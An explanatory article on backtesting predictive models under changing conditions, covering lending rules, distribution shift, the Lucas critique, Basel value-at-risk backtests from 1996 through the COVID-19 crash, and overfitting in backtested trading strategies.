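# Backtesting AI systems on past outcomes when conditions change

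## What a backtest is and what it assumes

A backtest scores a model or a decision rule on outcomes that have already happened, as if it had been in use at the time. Banks backtest their estimates of trading losses, investment firms test their trading strategies this way, and epidemiologists test their forecasts of deaths and hospital admissions. Weather and climate scientists call a forecast made after the date it covers a hindcast. Developers of AI systems do something similar when they ask a language model about past events, or feed old conversations to a new model before releasing it.

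Backtests are quick and easy to run because the outcomes are already recorded. *Investment Model Validation* (Simonian, 2024) describes investment researchers running them at every stage of a model's development, starting with the first toy version. But people who run backtests usually want to know how a system will perform in the future, and a good score on past outcomes is a guide to that only to the extent that conditions stay the same.

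### One rule, eleven years

A hypothetical small lender has ten years of loan records. Its analyst writes a rule that uses an applicant's income, occupation, debts and local unemployment rate to predict whether they will repay. The analyst fits the rule to loans from years 1 to 8 and checks it on loans from years 9 and 10. The lender starts using it in year 11. The predictions are wrong for 6% of borrowers in years 1 to 8, 9% in years 9 and 10, and 15% in year 11.

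The 6% is an in-sample error, meaning that it was measured on the same loans used to fit the rule. In-sample errors tend to be too low, because fitting picks up accidents in the data as well as regularities. An out-of-sample test uses data that the analyst kept out of the fitting. The analyst could hold out a random tenth of the loans from years 1 to 8, but those loans would come from the same years, and the same economy, as the rest. The 9% comes from an out-of-time test, which is stricter because it uses a period later than all the data that went into the model. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with two other US bank regulators, lists out-of-sample and out-of-time testing separately. Forecasters often say "out-of-sample" when they mean a test on the end of a series, as Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022) do in *Forecast Evaluation for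 Data Scientists*.

Two test years are not many, and they may have been unusual. A rolling-origin test moves the forecast date forward a year at a time. The analyst fits the rule on years 1 to 4 and predicts year 5, then fits on years 1 to 5 and predicts year 6, and so on up to year 10, which gives six out-of-time tests. The analyst can keep all the old loans in each new fit or drop the oldest as new ones arrive. Dropping them makes sense when the distant past is no longer informative.

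How much time order matters depends on how much the underlying process changes. *A comparison of machine learning model validation schemes for non-stationary time series* (Schnaubelt, 2019) tested eight ways of splitting data. Each used the first four fifths of a series to estimate the model's error on the last fifth, which stood in for the future. On simulated series, cross-validation, which holds out slices of the data in turn regardless of date, gave the best estimates when the process stayed constant. When the process drifted, cross-validation often gave the worst estimates, and time-ordered tests came closer. On S&P 500 share prices from 1990 to 2015, the gap was about 10% of the error estimate. That improvement is useful, but it would not have warned the lender that 9% would become 15%.

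Look-ahead leakage can also occur in a test that keeps the years in order. It happens when information from after the forecast date reaches the model or the test. In the lender's case, the unemployment rate is a likely source, because statistical offices publish a first figure and revise it later, and the analyst's database may hold only the revised one. The remedy is point-in-time data, which are data exactly as they stood on the forecast date. Loan outcomes can leak too. A loan made in December of year 8 may default the following summer, so nobody could have known how to label it at the start of year 9. Hewamalage and colleagues describe other cases, such as smoothing a whole series before splitting it, or basing a "one-day-ahead" forecast on full-day averages, which aren't available until the day ends. For a language model, the relevant date is the training cutoff, after which its training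 data contain little or nothing. If a question concerns an earlier event, a correct answer may come from recall.

A prospective test prevents this kind of leak because it records the forecasts or decisions before the outcomes exist. The lender could have spent year 11 on shadow running, which means running the new system on live inputs without letting its output take effect. The loan officers would have kept making the decisions while the analyst saved the rule's predictions for later, though the lender would have had to wait a year.

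Some models predict a range instead of a yes or no. The natural score for these is coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside the predicted range. The tester compares this with the intended share. Bank supervisors similarly count exceptions, which are days when a bank's trading loss is larger than a threshold that its own risk model estimates losses will rarely exceed.

### The part of the error that a backtest measures

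All of these tests rest on one assumption: the process that produces outcomes while the model is in use resembles the process that produced them in the test period. A regime change, a lasting or abrupt change in that process which makes earlier data describe it less well, breaks the assumption. The bookkeeping is simple:

**error in use = error in the test + change due to shift**

For the lender, 15 = 9 + 6. This is true by definition, since the 6 is just the difference between 15 and 9. The equation is useful because it shows that the backtest measures only the 9.

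Even the first term is noisy. If years 9 and 10 held 400 loans, the 9% has a margin of error of roughly three percentage points either way from chance alone. That calculation assumes the loans are independent, but they are not, since one factory closure can make dozens default together. Simonian raises the same problem in finance, where the S&P 500 has only one history, unlike a drug trial with hundreds of patients who each have their own.

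A longer record reduces the noise but helps much less with the second term, the change in error over time. A rolling-origin test shows how much the error changed from year to year in the past, which is some guide to how much it might change again, but only for the kinds of change in the record. The second term can be much larger than the first. Stock and Watson (2003), in *Forecasting Output and Inflation*, tested whether asset prices predicted inflation and output growth in seven rich countries between 1959 and 1999. Some did, in some countries and periods, but how well they had predicted in the past was largely unrelated to how well they predicted afterwards.

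### Four kinds of change

If a delivery company opens a depot in town and many more self-employed drivers apply for loans, the rule's overall error rises, because the rule was always worse at predicting self-employed borrowers. No type of borrower has become harder to predict. Statisticians call this kind of change in the inputs covariate shift.

The relation between inputs and outcome may also change, which is usually called concept shift or outcome shift. For example, after interest rates rise, a self-employed borrower who would have repaid a loan last year cannot repay it now, even with the same income and debts. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) uses nearly the same example.

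Invented figures for the lender show how the two combine:

| Borrowers | Share, years 9–10 | Error, years 9–10 | Share, year 11 | Error, year 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salaried | 80% | 5% | 60% | 5% |
| Self-employed | 20% | 25% | 40% | 30% |

The test error is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 25 = 9%. With year 11's mix of borrowers and the old error rates, it would be 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 25 = 13%, so the change in inputs adds four points. Using the new error rate for the self-employed raises it to 15%, so the change in the relation between inputs and outcomes adds two more points. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) starts from this split to find the groups of people for whom a model's performance has dropped.

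It matters whether the mix of cases has changed or similar cases now have different outcomes, because the remedies differ. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) describes a model that predicts who has a job. It was right for 70% of people in West Virginia, where it was trained, and for 61% in Maryland. If Maryland just has more of the people who were already hard to predict, reweighting the West Virginia data may help. If similar people have different chances of having a job in the two states, fixing the model may require new data from Maryland. Telling these causes apart means comparing similar people across the two states, which works only for kinds of people who appear in both. It also requires outcomes from the new setting, so it can explain a failure only after the fact.

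Rossi (2022) advises economic forecasters not to rely on testing whether the underlying relation has changed, because breaks in a model's parameters are neither necessary nor sufficient for its forecasting performance to change. The lender's table shows why they are not necessary, because four of the six points came without any change in the relation.

A change in how outcomes are measured can look like a change in the world. Suppose the lender starts counting a loan as defaulted when a payment is 60 days late instead of 90. Borrowers behave as before, but more of them now count as defaulting, so some predictions that would have been scored as right are scored as wrong. In the data, this looks like a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes, and *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) classifies a moved threshold that way. The lender can correct for it by using its records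 to apply the same threshold to every loan. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) describe a harder case from epidemiology in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*. Case counts depend on both the number of infections and the share detected, and the counts alone are not enough to separate the two.

Finally, people may respond to the model itself. A traffic service forecasts a clear road, drivers switch to it, and the road fills up. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces this concern to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any authoritative economic forecast would alter the outcome it was about. It also gives the classic reply from the 1950s, that if the outcome varies continuously with the forecast, at least one forecast will come true after publication. Suppose a forecast that 20% of the road will be congested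 draws in enough drivers to congest 68% of it, while a forecast of 50% leads to 50%. The second forecast comes true, but a backtest on days before the service existed cannot find it, because drivers on those days were not responding to any forecast. Once the service is running, the response may appear in the data as changed inputs or as a changed relation between inputs and outcomes. *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed* (2022) shows that introducing a predictor can change the relation even when the inputs stay the same.

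### The Lucas critique

Economists call a version of this problem the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas's *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). Governments at the time compared policies using models fitted to past data. Lucas objected that those models summarise how people behaved under the old policy, and that people who understand a new policy will behave differently.

One of Lucas's examples was the Phillips curve, the tendency of high inflation to go with high output and low unemployment. On Lucas's account, firms produce more when prices rise faster than they expected, because they mistake part of the general rise for a better price for their own goods. In numbers chosen for illustration:

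**output above trend = 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)**

When everyone expects 2% inflation, a year of 4% inflation brings output 1% above trend. An economist who plots output against inflation over a period with these expectations will find a dependable relation, and it will pass an out-of-time test on any later year in which people still expect 2%. If the government then raises inflation to 4% permanently, the fitted relation implies output 1% above trend every year. But firms come to expect 4%, so the gap between actual and expected inflation falls to zero and output returns to trend.

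The errors can be large. Lucas calculated the effect of a temporary investment tax credit that is, on average, off for five years and then on for one. The effect was about 4.5 times what a standard method implied, because that method treated every credit as permanent and so did not account for the rush to invest before the credit lapsed.

Lucas did not think the models forecast badly, and his critique mostly doesn't apply to short-term forecasts, since behaviour usually adjusts slowly and forecasters keep refitting the models. But he considered the models' comparisons between policies invalid, however well the models forecast, whether on past data or ahead of time. So even a prospective test can't show that a model's policy comparisons are valid if it tests only forecasts.

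### Testing a forecast and testing a decision

A rain forecast is easy to score by checking whether it rained. A decision rule is harder to score because we need to know what would have happened if someone had followed it, and history shows only the outcome of the action somebody took. That history is enough when the action does not affect the events being recorded. Rain falls whether or not anyone carries an umbrella, so ten years of rainfall records show which umbrella rule would have worked best. Past prices can be used in nearly the same way to test a trading rule for an investor too small to move them.

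A lender does not know the outcome of every application, because a loan it refused has no repayment record. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) gives hiring as another example, since an employer sees job performance only for the people it hired. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

Suppose 1,000 people applied in year 10. The loan officers approved 600 of them. The new rule would also have approved 600, but not the same ones:

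| Who would approve | Applicants | Repaid | Defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers and rule | 500 | 460 | 40 |
| Officers only | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Rule only | 100 | unknown | unknown |
| Neither | 300 | unknown | unknown |

Each repaid loan earns 100 dollars and each default costs 500. The officers' choices earned 54,000 − 30,000 = 24,000 dollars. Under the rule, the 500 shared loans would have earned 26,000. The rule's other 100 loans, which nobody made, could have added 10,000 dollars if every borrower repaid or lost 50,000 if all defaulted. The rule's total is therefore between a loss of 24,000 and a gain of 36,000. It beats the officers if fewer than 20 of those 100 people would have defaulted, but the year 10 records can't show how many would have.

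The usual solution is to assume that the 100 would have repaid at the same rate as approved applicants with the same recorded details. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that this requires two conditions. Among applicants with the same recorded details, approval must have been unrelated to whether they would repay, and every type of applicant must have had some chance of approval. The first condition is doubtful because a loan officer may have turned someone down over an evasive answer that was never recorded, just as a judge deciding on bail sees things in court that aren't in the file. In that case, the 100 are worse risks than the approved applicants they are compared with, and the backtest makes the rule look better than it is.

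The same gap affects the lender's original 9%. That figure is an error rate among people the loan officers had approved, but a lender that replaces its officers with the rule will apply the rule to all applicants.

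## Bank value-at-risk models, 1996 to 2026

In 1996 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, an international body, introduced a rule that a bank must hold more capital, which is the shareholders' money that absorbs losses, if its model of trading losses does badly in a backtest. Markets have changed sharply at least twice since then, in 2007–09 and in March 2020, and both times banks recorded many exceptions, which are days when losses exceed the model's estimate.

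The models estimate value-at-risk (VaR), a loss that a portfolio should exceed only with a small, stated probability over a set period. If a bank's one-day 99% VaR is $10 million, the bank estimates a 1% chance of losing more than $10 million tomorrow. In a trading year of about 250 days, it should see two or three exceptions, which are days when the loss exceeds VaR. VaR does not measure how large those losses will be, so a loss on one of those days could be $11 million or $400 million.

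### How banks calculate it

The most common method is historical simulation. The bank calculates what its current positions would have gained or lost on each of, say, the last 500 trading days, using that day's market price changes. The fifth-worst of the 500 results is roughly the 99% VaR. If the five worst results are losses of 5.0%, 3.9%, 3.2%, 2.7% and 2.4% of the portfolio's value, the VaR is 2.4%.

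Then the market turns and the portfolio loses 5% in a day. That loss enters the window, an ordinary day from two years ago drops out, and the fifth-worst loss becomes 2.7%. Every day in the window has the same weight, so one large loss barely changes the estimate.

A GARCH model (the letters stand for generalised autoregressive conditional heteroskedasticity) gives recent days more weight. It forecasts tomorrow's volatility, the typical size of a daily move, from today's. With illustrative weights, and moves measured in per cent:

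**tomorrow's variance = 0.12 + 0.59 × today's forecast variance + 0.29 × (today's surprise)²**

Variance is volatility squared, and the surprise is the difference between today's return and the expected return. When typical moves are 1%, the three terms add up to 1 and the volatility forecast stays at 1%. If returns follow a bell curve, the worst 1% of days lie more than 2.33 times the volatility below the average, so the VaR is about 2.3%. After the same 5% loss, the variance rises to 0.12 + 0.59 + 0.29 × 25 = 7.96. That raises volatility to 2.8% and the VaR to 6.6%, compared with 2.7% under historical simulation.

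Large banks have mostly used historical simulation, the slower method, because it can easily handle a trading portfolio that depends on thousands of prices and interest rates. *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk* (O'Brien and Szerszen, 2014) covers five large US banks. Three used standard historical simulation, and a fourth used a version that gave recent volatility more influence. The banks used one to five years of market history. Some added new market data daily and others only once a quarter, with an average delay of about a month.

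### The 1996 test and its error rates

The Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) requires banks to calculate a one-day 99% VaR at the end of each day and compare it with the next day's trading result. Every quarter, they count the exceptions (days when the loss exceeded VaR) over the last twelve months. Despite its name, this is an ongoing prospective test. Banks calculate each VaR figure before the trading result is known, so look-ahead leakage isn't a concern.

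The Committee chose a one-day horizon because a bank's positions change too much over ten days for the comparison to be meaningful. Even within a day, traders buy and sell, and the bank collects fees that can hide a loss. The Committee therefore urged banks to run the test on hypothetical results too, meaning what they would have gained or lost by keeping the previous evening's positions unchanged.

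The number of exceptions determines a multiplier, which the bank applies to its VaR to work out its required capital. The chances below come from the Committee's own calculations:

| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier | Chance if true coverage is 99% | Chance if 98% | Chance if 97% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | Green | 3.00 | 89.2% | 43.9% | 12.8% |
| 5–9 | Yellow | 3.40 to 3.85 | 10.8% | 53.1% | 65.1% |
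| 10 or more | Red | 4.00 | under 0.1% | 3.0% | 22.1% |

An accurate model has five or more exceptions, enough to leave the green zone, in 10.8% of years by chance. Over ten separate years, it has about a two-in-three chance of leaving the zone at least once. A model with only 97% coverage has three times as many exceptions as it should, yet it stays in the green zone in 12.8% of years. If trading results follow a bell curve, a correct VaR is nearly 25% larger than one that covers only 97% of days.

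A longer test would separate good models from bad ones much better. With 1,000 days and a limit of 15 exceptions, an accurate model would fail about 5% of the time, and a model with 97% coverage would pass less than 1% of the time. But such a test would take four years, and by the end the early results might come from a market that no longer existed. The Committee wanted as many days as possible but also a test it could repeat regularly, so it settled on one year.

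Because the Committee knew the count was noisy, it let banks defend their models in the yellow zone. A supervisor should normally raise the multiplier, but the bank can try to show that its model is sound. The Committee based the size of the increases on a rough calculation. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest 98% coverage, and under a normal distribution the 99% VaR is about 1.14 times the 98% VaR, so the multiplier should rise from 3 to about 3.4. In the red zone, the increase to 4 is meant to be automatic.

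The Committee allowed for leniency in one case, a "major regime shift" in financial markets, which could change volatilities and correlations so quickly that even an accurate model would have many exceptions in a short time. Because those exceptions would share one cause, they would be weaker evidence against the model than the same number of unrelated exceptions. A supervisor could then simply require the bank to update its model as quickly as possible. The Committee wanted this leniency only "under the most extraordinary circumstances". It also conceded that no VaR model is immune to such shifts, since all of them predict future markets from past ones.

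### Five US banks before and during the financial crisis

O'Brien and Szerszen obtained the daily VaR figures and trading results that five banks had reported to the Federal Reserve from the early 2000s through the financial crisis. Almost all of the exceptions came after the start of June 2007, around when the market for mortgage-backed securities began to collapse. Over the whole period, though, the exception rate at all but one bank was statistically indistinguishable from the promised 1%, so the models would have seemed to work well to anyone who looked only at that rate.

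| Bank | Bank's own model, before June 2007 | Bank's own model, from June 2007 | GARCH model, from June 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | 4.0% | 3.3% |
| 2 | 0.0% | 10.0% | 3.4% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 3.4% | 3.1% |
| 4 | 0.0% | 5.1% | 2.4% |
| 5 | 0.0% | 2.7% | 3.1% |

The pre-crisis record for bank 5 begins only in 2005. A rate of 2.7% means about seven exceptions a year, and 10% means 25. The long-run average looked right because two errors cancelled out. For example, a bank with a 0.3% exception rate on 1,600 calm days and a 4% rate on 400 turbulent days averages 1.04%.

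The first error, excess caution, made the models look safe. Before the crisis, the average VaR at most of these banks was about twice the level that would have produced exceptions on 1% of days. Part of the gap arose because the banks counted fees in their trading results but not in their VaR. Bank 2 went more than five years without an exception, which had less than a four-in-a-million chance of happening with an accurate model. The Basel test doesn't flag results like these because it has no penalty for too few exceptions. They were also a poor guide to the crisis, since bank 2 later had the highest exception rate of the five.

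### Coverage and independence

A coverage test checks whether the number of exceptions matches the expected rate, while an independence test checks whether an exception today makes another more likely. O'Brien and Szerszen used both, and every bank failed the independence test over the whole period.

A made-up record shows how a model can pass one test and fail the other. Over 1,000 days a bank has 10 exceptions, on days 601, 602, 603, 610, 618, 619, 627, 633, 641 and 650. The coverage test compares the likelihood of this record at a true exception rate of 1% with its likelihood at the observed rate. The observed rate is exactly 1%, so the test statistic is zero and the model passes.

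The standard independence test looks at pairs of consecutive days:

| | Next day: no exception | Next day: exception | Chance of an exception next day |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a day without an exception | 982 | 7 | 0.7% |
| After an exception | 7 | 3 | 30% |

If the exceptions were independent, both chances would be about 1%. The test compares the likelihood of the record under a single shared rate with its likelihood under two separate rates:

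**test statistic = 2 × (log-likelihood with two rates − log-likelihood with one rate)**

The statistic for this record is 16.5. If the exceptions were independent, the statistic would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time, so the model clearly fails.

This version of the test detects clustering only when exceptions fall on consecutive days. If the ten exceptions had fallen in the same 50 days but never on consecutive days, the statistic would have been about 0.2 and the model would have passed. O'Brien and Szerszen therefore also used a test based on the number of days between exceptions. Independent exceptions at a 1% rate should come about 100 days apart on average. Here they come about five days apart, after a gap of 600 days. The chance that ten independent exceptions would all fall within a single 50-day period is less than one in a billion.

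The Basel test's error rates assume that days are independent, and the test has no separate check for that assumption. It still detects a cluster like this one, because ten exceptions in its one-year window put the bank in the red zone. But the bank enters the red zone on day 650, after it has taken the losses.

### Why the exceptions clustered

The banks' VaR figures moved too slowly, taking months to catch up as losses grew. O'Brien and Szerszen separated fast from slow movements in trading results and in VaR. During the crisis, cycles shorter than three months accounted for 80% to 98% of the variation in the size of daily gains and losses, but only 10% to 22% of the variation in VaR.

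O'Brien and Szerszen also fitted GARCH models to each bank's past trading results. These models reacted faster, and at most of the banks their exceptions no longer clustered. Their exception rates were lower than those of the banks' own models at four of the five banks, and much lower at bank 2. But the rates were still two to three times too high. The GARCH models also overreacted to single large losses, so their VaR was often too large on the days that followed. They couldn't replace a bank's internal model, because they use only the portfolio's total result and can't show which positions are risky.

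Counting exceptions also ignores their size. On its worst day in the crisis, bank 2's loss exceeded its VaR by about 38 times its average VaR for the period. The Basel count treats that day as one exception, the same as a day when the loss exceeds VaR by a dollar. Under the 1996 framework, supervisors should worry more about large overshoots, but the multiplier doesn't depend on their size.

This had also happened before the crisis. O'Brien and Szerszeń (2017) cite earlier work by Berkowitz and O'Brien on six large US banks from 1998 to 2000. Those banks' VaR figures were too cautious overall, but exceptions clustered after Russia defaulted on its debt in August 1998. O'Brien and Szerszeń's paper, *An evaluation of bank measures for market risk*, extended the study beyond the crisis and found the banks' models overly conservative again.

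### March 2020

The next large cluster of exceptions came when COVID-19 reached financial markets. *Banks' Backtesting Exceptions during the COVID-19 Crash* (Abboud, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) covers nine banks that US supervisors treat as important to the whole financial system. These banks had 57 exceptions in the first quarter of 2020, or 6.3 each, while an accurate model would average about 0.6 per quarter. Losses on corporate credit contributed to 50 of the exceptions and losses on interest-rate positions to 32, and many involved both.

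To find out whether the banks' models were to blame, Abboud and colleagues ran simple models on a simple portfolio, made up of equal parts US shares, government bonds and corporate bonds:

| Model | Exceptions, first quarter of 2020 |
|---|---|
| GARCH, updated daily | 6 |
| GARCH, daily data but weights fixed in 2019 | 9 |
| Historical simulation | 9 |
| GARCH, data a week late and weights fixed in 2019 | 11 |

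The banks' average of 6.3 was close to the best of these, even though their portfolios were far more complicated.

Under US rules at the time, required capital for trading depended on the multiplier, the current VaR and a second, "stressed" VaR based on the worst period on record, which before 2020 almost always meant 2008. VaR was already rising. The exceptions would also have raised the multiplier, which would have added about $3.3 billion to banks' capital requirements, or 9% of the total for market risk. US regulators prevented this in two steps. In March and April 2020 they let certain banks keep their multiplier from the end of 2019, as a notice from the OCC (2020), one of the three federal bank regulators, confirms. That relief ran until 30 September. Later they excluded all exceptions that occurred between 6 and 27 March from the count. Those exceptions would otherwise have stayed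 in the 250-day window until about March 2021 and could have raised multipliers once the relief ended.

### Extraordinary markets, or a test switched off

Abboud and colleagues at the Federal Reserve concluded that unusual markets were the main cause and that the models had no major defects. They noted that the S&P 500 fell 12% on its worst day, compared with 6% on a one-in-a-hundred day in 2007–09. From peak to trough it fell 34%, which was worse than the 26% in the severe scenario that the Federal Reserve had published for its stress tests that February. The relation between one day's volatility and the next also changed. The 0.29 in the GARCH formula above is their estimate for 6 March 2020, and three weeks later the estimate was 0.39. With the later weights, which a bank could not have known on 6 March, a 5% loss in a calm market would raise the VaR to about 7.5% instead of 6.6%.

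They also describe a practical reason for relief. Higher requirements during a crash could make banks lend less and stop buying and selling securities for customers, which would worsen it. The largest banks were still making money overall because their profits on new trades exceeded their losses on existing positions.

On the other reading, the regulators suspended the test just when it had detected a problem. The multiplier is meant to make banks hold more capital when losses exceed their VaR too often, and losses did exceed it too often. If other models would have failed just as often, the banks did no worse than their peers, but this also suggests that the whole family of models understates risk when markets change. Some models also did worse than others. The number of exceptions ranged from 6 to 11 depending on how fresh the data and weights were, and Abboud and colleagues cite evidence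 that trading-desk models were slow to take in new information in March 2020. They also acknowledge that banks tend to set VaR cautiously, which may have kept the number of exceptions down, so the average of 6.3 is less reassuring than it would be if the models were neutral.

Some of the evidence that markets were extraordinary is also weaker than it looks. Comparing the worst day of 2020 with a one-in-a-hundred day in 2007–09 exaggerates the difference, because the worst day of the earlier crisis was more severe than that. The profits on new trades depended on heavy trading volumes, so banks had no such cushion in 2008, when trading dried up.

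The benchmark comparison is decent evidence that the banks had not built their models unusually badly, so raising the multiplier to punish bad modelling would have made little sense. But whatever the cause, the models fell short of 99% coverage that quarter. The temporary cap was enough to protect lending during the crash. Deleting the exceptions went further by removing the worst three weeks from the models' performance record. The remaining count is still useful for identifying a badly built model, but not for estimating how much a bank might lose in the next crash.

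### The Basel rules now

The current Basel rules keep the old test and add others. The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* chapter on backtesting, in force since January 2023, still has banks count exceptions over 250 days and uses the same three zones, though the yellow zone is now called amber and the multiplier runs from 1.5 to 2. Banks must count exceptions for both actual and hypothetical results and use the larger number. A day with missing data counts as an exception.

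Each trading desk must now pass its own backtest. A desk that has more than 12 exceptions in a year at the 99% level, or more than 30 at the 97.5% level, must switch from its own model to the supervisors' standard formula. Testing each desk can reveal problems that don't show in the bank-wide total, since one desk's gains may offset another's losses. But the limits are generous. According to the probabilities in the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*, a desk whose 99% VaR covers only 95% of days would stay within the first limit 51.8% of the time, though it may still exceed the second.

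Trading desks also face a check that doesn't depend on rare losses. Each day the bank compares the profit or loss calculated by its risk model with that calculated by its traders' pricing systems. If the two differ too much over 250 days, the desk can no longer use the risk model. The comparison can reveal that the model omits a risk the desk is exposed to.

A change in how banks calculate capital may matter more than any of these tests. The main measure is now expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 2.5% of cases, which takes account of how large the extreme losses are. The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* chapter on capital requirements makes banks base it on a period of stress. A bank must search a record going back at least to 2007 for the twelve months that would have hurt its current portfolio most. Many newer products have no prices from that far back, so the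 bank calculates the stressed loss from a smaller set of prices with long histories, then scales it up:

**capital measure = stressed loss, small set × (current loss, full set ÷ current loss, small set)**

The ratio can't go below 1. If the stressed loss is $100 million and the current losses are $30 million on the full set and $25 million on the small one, the measure is $120 million. A few calm years can no longer shrink the requirement as they shrink an ordinary VaR, because the bad year stays in the calculation. The measure therefore depends much less on recent conditions, but it is still based on past ones. A bank that had prepared for a repeat of 2008 would still have found parts of March 2020 worse.

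Expected shortfall is also harder to estimate than VaR. When O'Brien and Szerszen calculated it for their five banks with a GARCH-based model, the estimates for exception days during the crisis were 17% to 45% below the banks' average losses on those days. Supervisors still use VaR exceptions to test the models that produce expected shortfall.

The Basel Committee has given up on ordinary backtesting for some risks. Banks must estimate a loss from company defaults so large that they should exceed it in only one year out of a thousand, and no bank has nearly enough years of data to check that estimate. The rules instead call for stress tests and for checks on how much the results change when the assumptions do, and these must go beyond past events.

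The regime-shift clause also remains in force and now covers trading desks. If market stress causes accurate models at several banks to fail at the same time, supervisors may let the desks keep using the models while the banks update them.

### US rules and the April 2026 guidance

The United States has been slower to adopt the newer Basel rules. US regulators withdrew a 2023 proposal and issued three new ones in March 2026, according to the R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026). That May, Bautzer and Wilkes reported in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* (2026) that the plan had no deadline for banks to comply.

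Separate guidance from the Federal Reserve covers the many other models that banks use, such as those for lending decisions. The revised version, SR 26-2, replaced the 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, in April 2026 and applies mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It recommends comparing a model's outputs with real outcomes, for example by backtesting, and monitoring the model as customers, products and markets change. If performance drops, the bank may need to adjust or rebuild the model. Unlike the capital rules, the guidance is not binding. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act if poor handling of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

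SR 26-2 covers traditional statistical models and AI, except for generative and agentic AI, which a footnote excludes because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". A bank that scores loan applications with a conventional machine-learning model therefore has guidance on testing it against outcomes. If the bank uses an agent built on a language model instead, the guidance leaves the bank's own risk management to decide which controls are appropriate.

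## Trading strategies chosen by backtest

Banks backtest risk models they already use, whereas investment firms usually backtest many possible trading strategies and then trade the one with the best record. This selection adds another error, because the best record among many strategies is usually due to luck as well as merit. If none of the strategies has any merit, the best record is due only to luck. Choosing a strategy that fits accidents in the past data is called overfitting.

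### The best of many worthless strategies

Investors commonly score a strategy by its Sharpe ratio:

**Sharpe ratio = average return above the risk-free rate ÷ standard deviation of that return**

The risk-free rate is what a safe investment such as short-term government debt pays. If a strategy beats that rate by 8 percentage points a year on average, and the standard deviation of its annual returns is 16%, its Sharpe ratio is 0.5.

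A backtest only estimates this ratio. For a strategy with no skill, the true ratio is zero, but the ratio measured over T years varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√T. Over five years, the standard deviation is about 0.45, so about one in 80 strategies with no skill will have a measured ratio above 1.

A firm that tries N such strategies and keeps the best can expect this ratio from the winner:

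**expected best ≈ s × [(1 − γ) × Z(1 − 1/N) + γ × Z(1 − 1/(N × e))]**

Here s is the standard deviation of the measured ratios, γ is about 0.577, e is about 2.718, and Z(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. For 1,000 strategies, the two Z values are 3.09 and 3.38, and the bracket comes to 3.26. Multiplying by 0.45 gives an annual Sharpe ratio of about 1.5, even though the strategies do nothing useful.

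| Strategies tried | Expected best, 1 year of data | 5 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| 1,000 | 3.3 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 1.7 | 0.9 |

Adding data helps much more than reducing the number of tries, but the oldest data may be out of date, as the Basel Committee recognised when it settled on a one-year test. It takes few tries to produce a misleading result. With five years of data, 45 are enough to raise the expected best Sharpe ratio to 1. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014) proved the general point in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, and noted that analysts rarely report how many versions they tried, so investors can't tell how far to discount a result.

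According to *Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (2018), the formula assumes that the measured ratios are normally distributed and that the trials are independent. But real trials overlap, so 1,000 variations on one idea may amount to only a few dozen independent trials. For example, a rule based on a 20-day price average will make nearly the same trades as one based on a 21-day average.

Holding back the last two years of data for an out-of-time test solves the problem only if the firm uses those years once. If it runs all 1,000 strategies on them and keeps the best, it has used those years to choose the strategy, and they no longer provide an independent test. Simonian expects most strategies from simple backtests to fail under closer testing or in live trading.

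### The deflated Sharpe ratio

Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, proposed a correction for the number of tries. It compares the winner's ratio with the expected best of N skill-less strategies instead of with zero:

**deflated Sharpe ratio = Φ[(measured ratio − expected best) × √(n − 1) ÷ √(1 − skew × ratio + ¼ (kurtosis − 1) × ratio²)]**

The function Φ turns the result into a probability, and n is the number of returns in the backtest. The ratios must be for the same period as the returns, so an annual ratio must be divided by √12 if the returns are monthly. The last square root adjusts for returns that don't follow a bell curve. Skew is negative when a strategy makes small gains most months and occasionally suffers a large loss. Kurtosis is 3 for a bell curve and rises when extreme months are common.

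Suppose the best of 1,000 strategies has an annual Sharpe ratio of 2 over 60 months. With no allowance for selection, the formula gives a probability of more than 99.99% that the strategy's true Sharpe ratio is above zero. The probability that it is above 1.46, the best ratio expected by chance from 1,000 strategies with no skill, is 87%. If the strategy's returns also have a skew of −1 and a kurtosis of 6, that probability falls to 80%.

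The deflated ratio of 87% is roughly the chance that a strategy whose true ratio was 1.46 would have scored below 2, not the chance that the strategy has skill. If all 1,000 strategies were worthless and independent, the normal approximation implies that the best would reach 2 in only about one in 250 searches. The 87% is therefore a reason for caution about how good the strategy is, but weaker evidence that it has no merit.

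The correction also depends on N being reported honestly. Even then, it accounts only for luck in the backtest, so a strategy that passes can still fail because the market changes.

### Backtests and later results on Quantopian

Quantopian was a website where members of the public wrote trading algorithms and backtested them on past prices. *All that glitters is not gold* (Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues, 2016) compared the backtests of 888 of these algorithms with at least six months of each algorithm's results from after its author had finished it.

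The Sharpe ratio in the backtest explained less than 2.5% of the variation in later performance. Volatility and the largest fall from a peak were better predictors. A machine-learning model that combined many features of the backtest explained 17% of the variation among algorithms that Wiecki and colleagues had kept out of its training.

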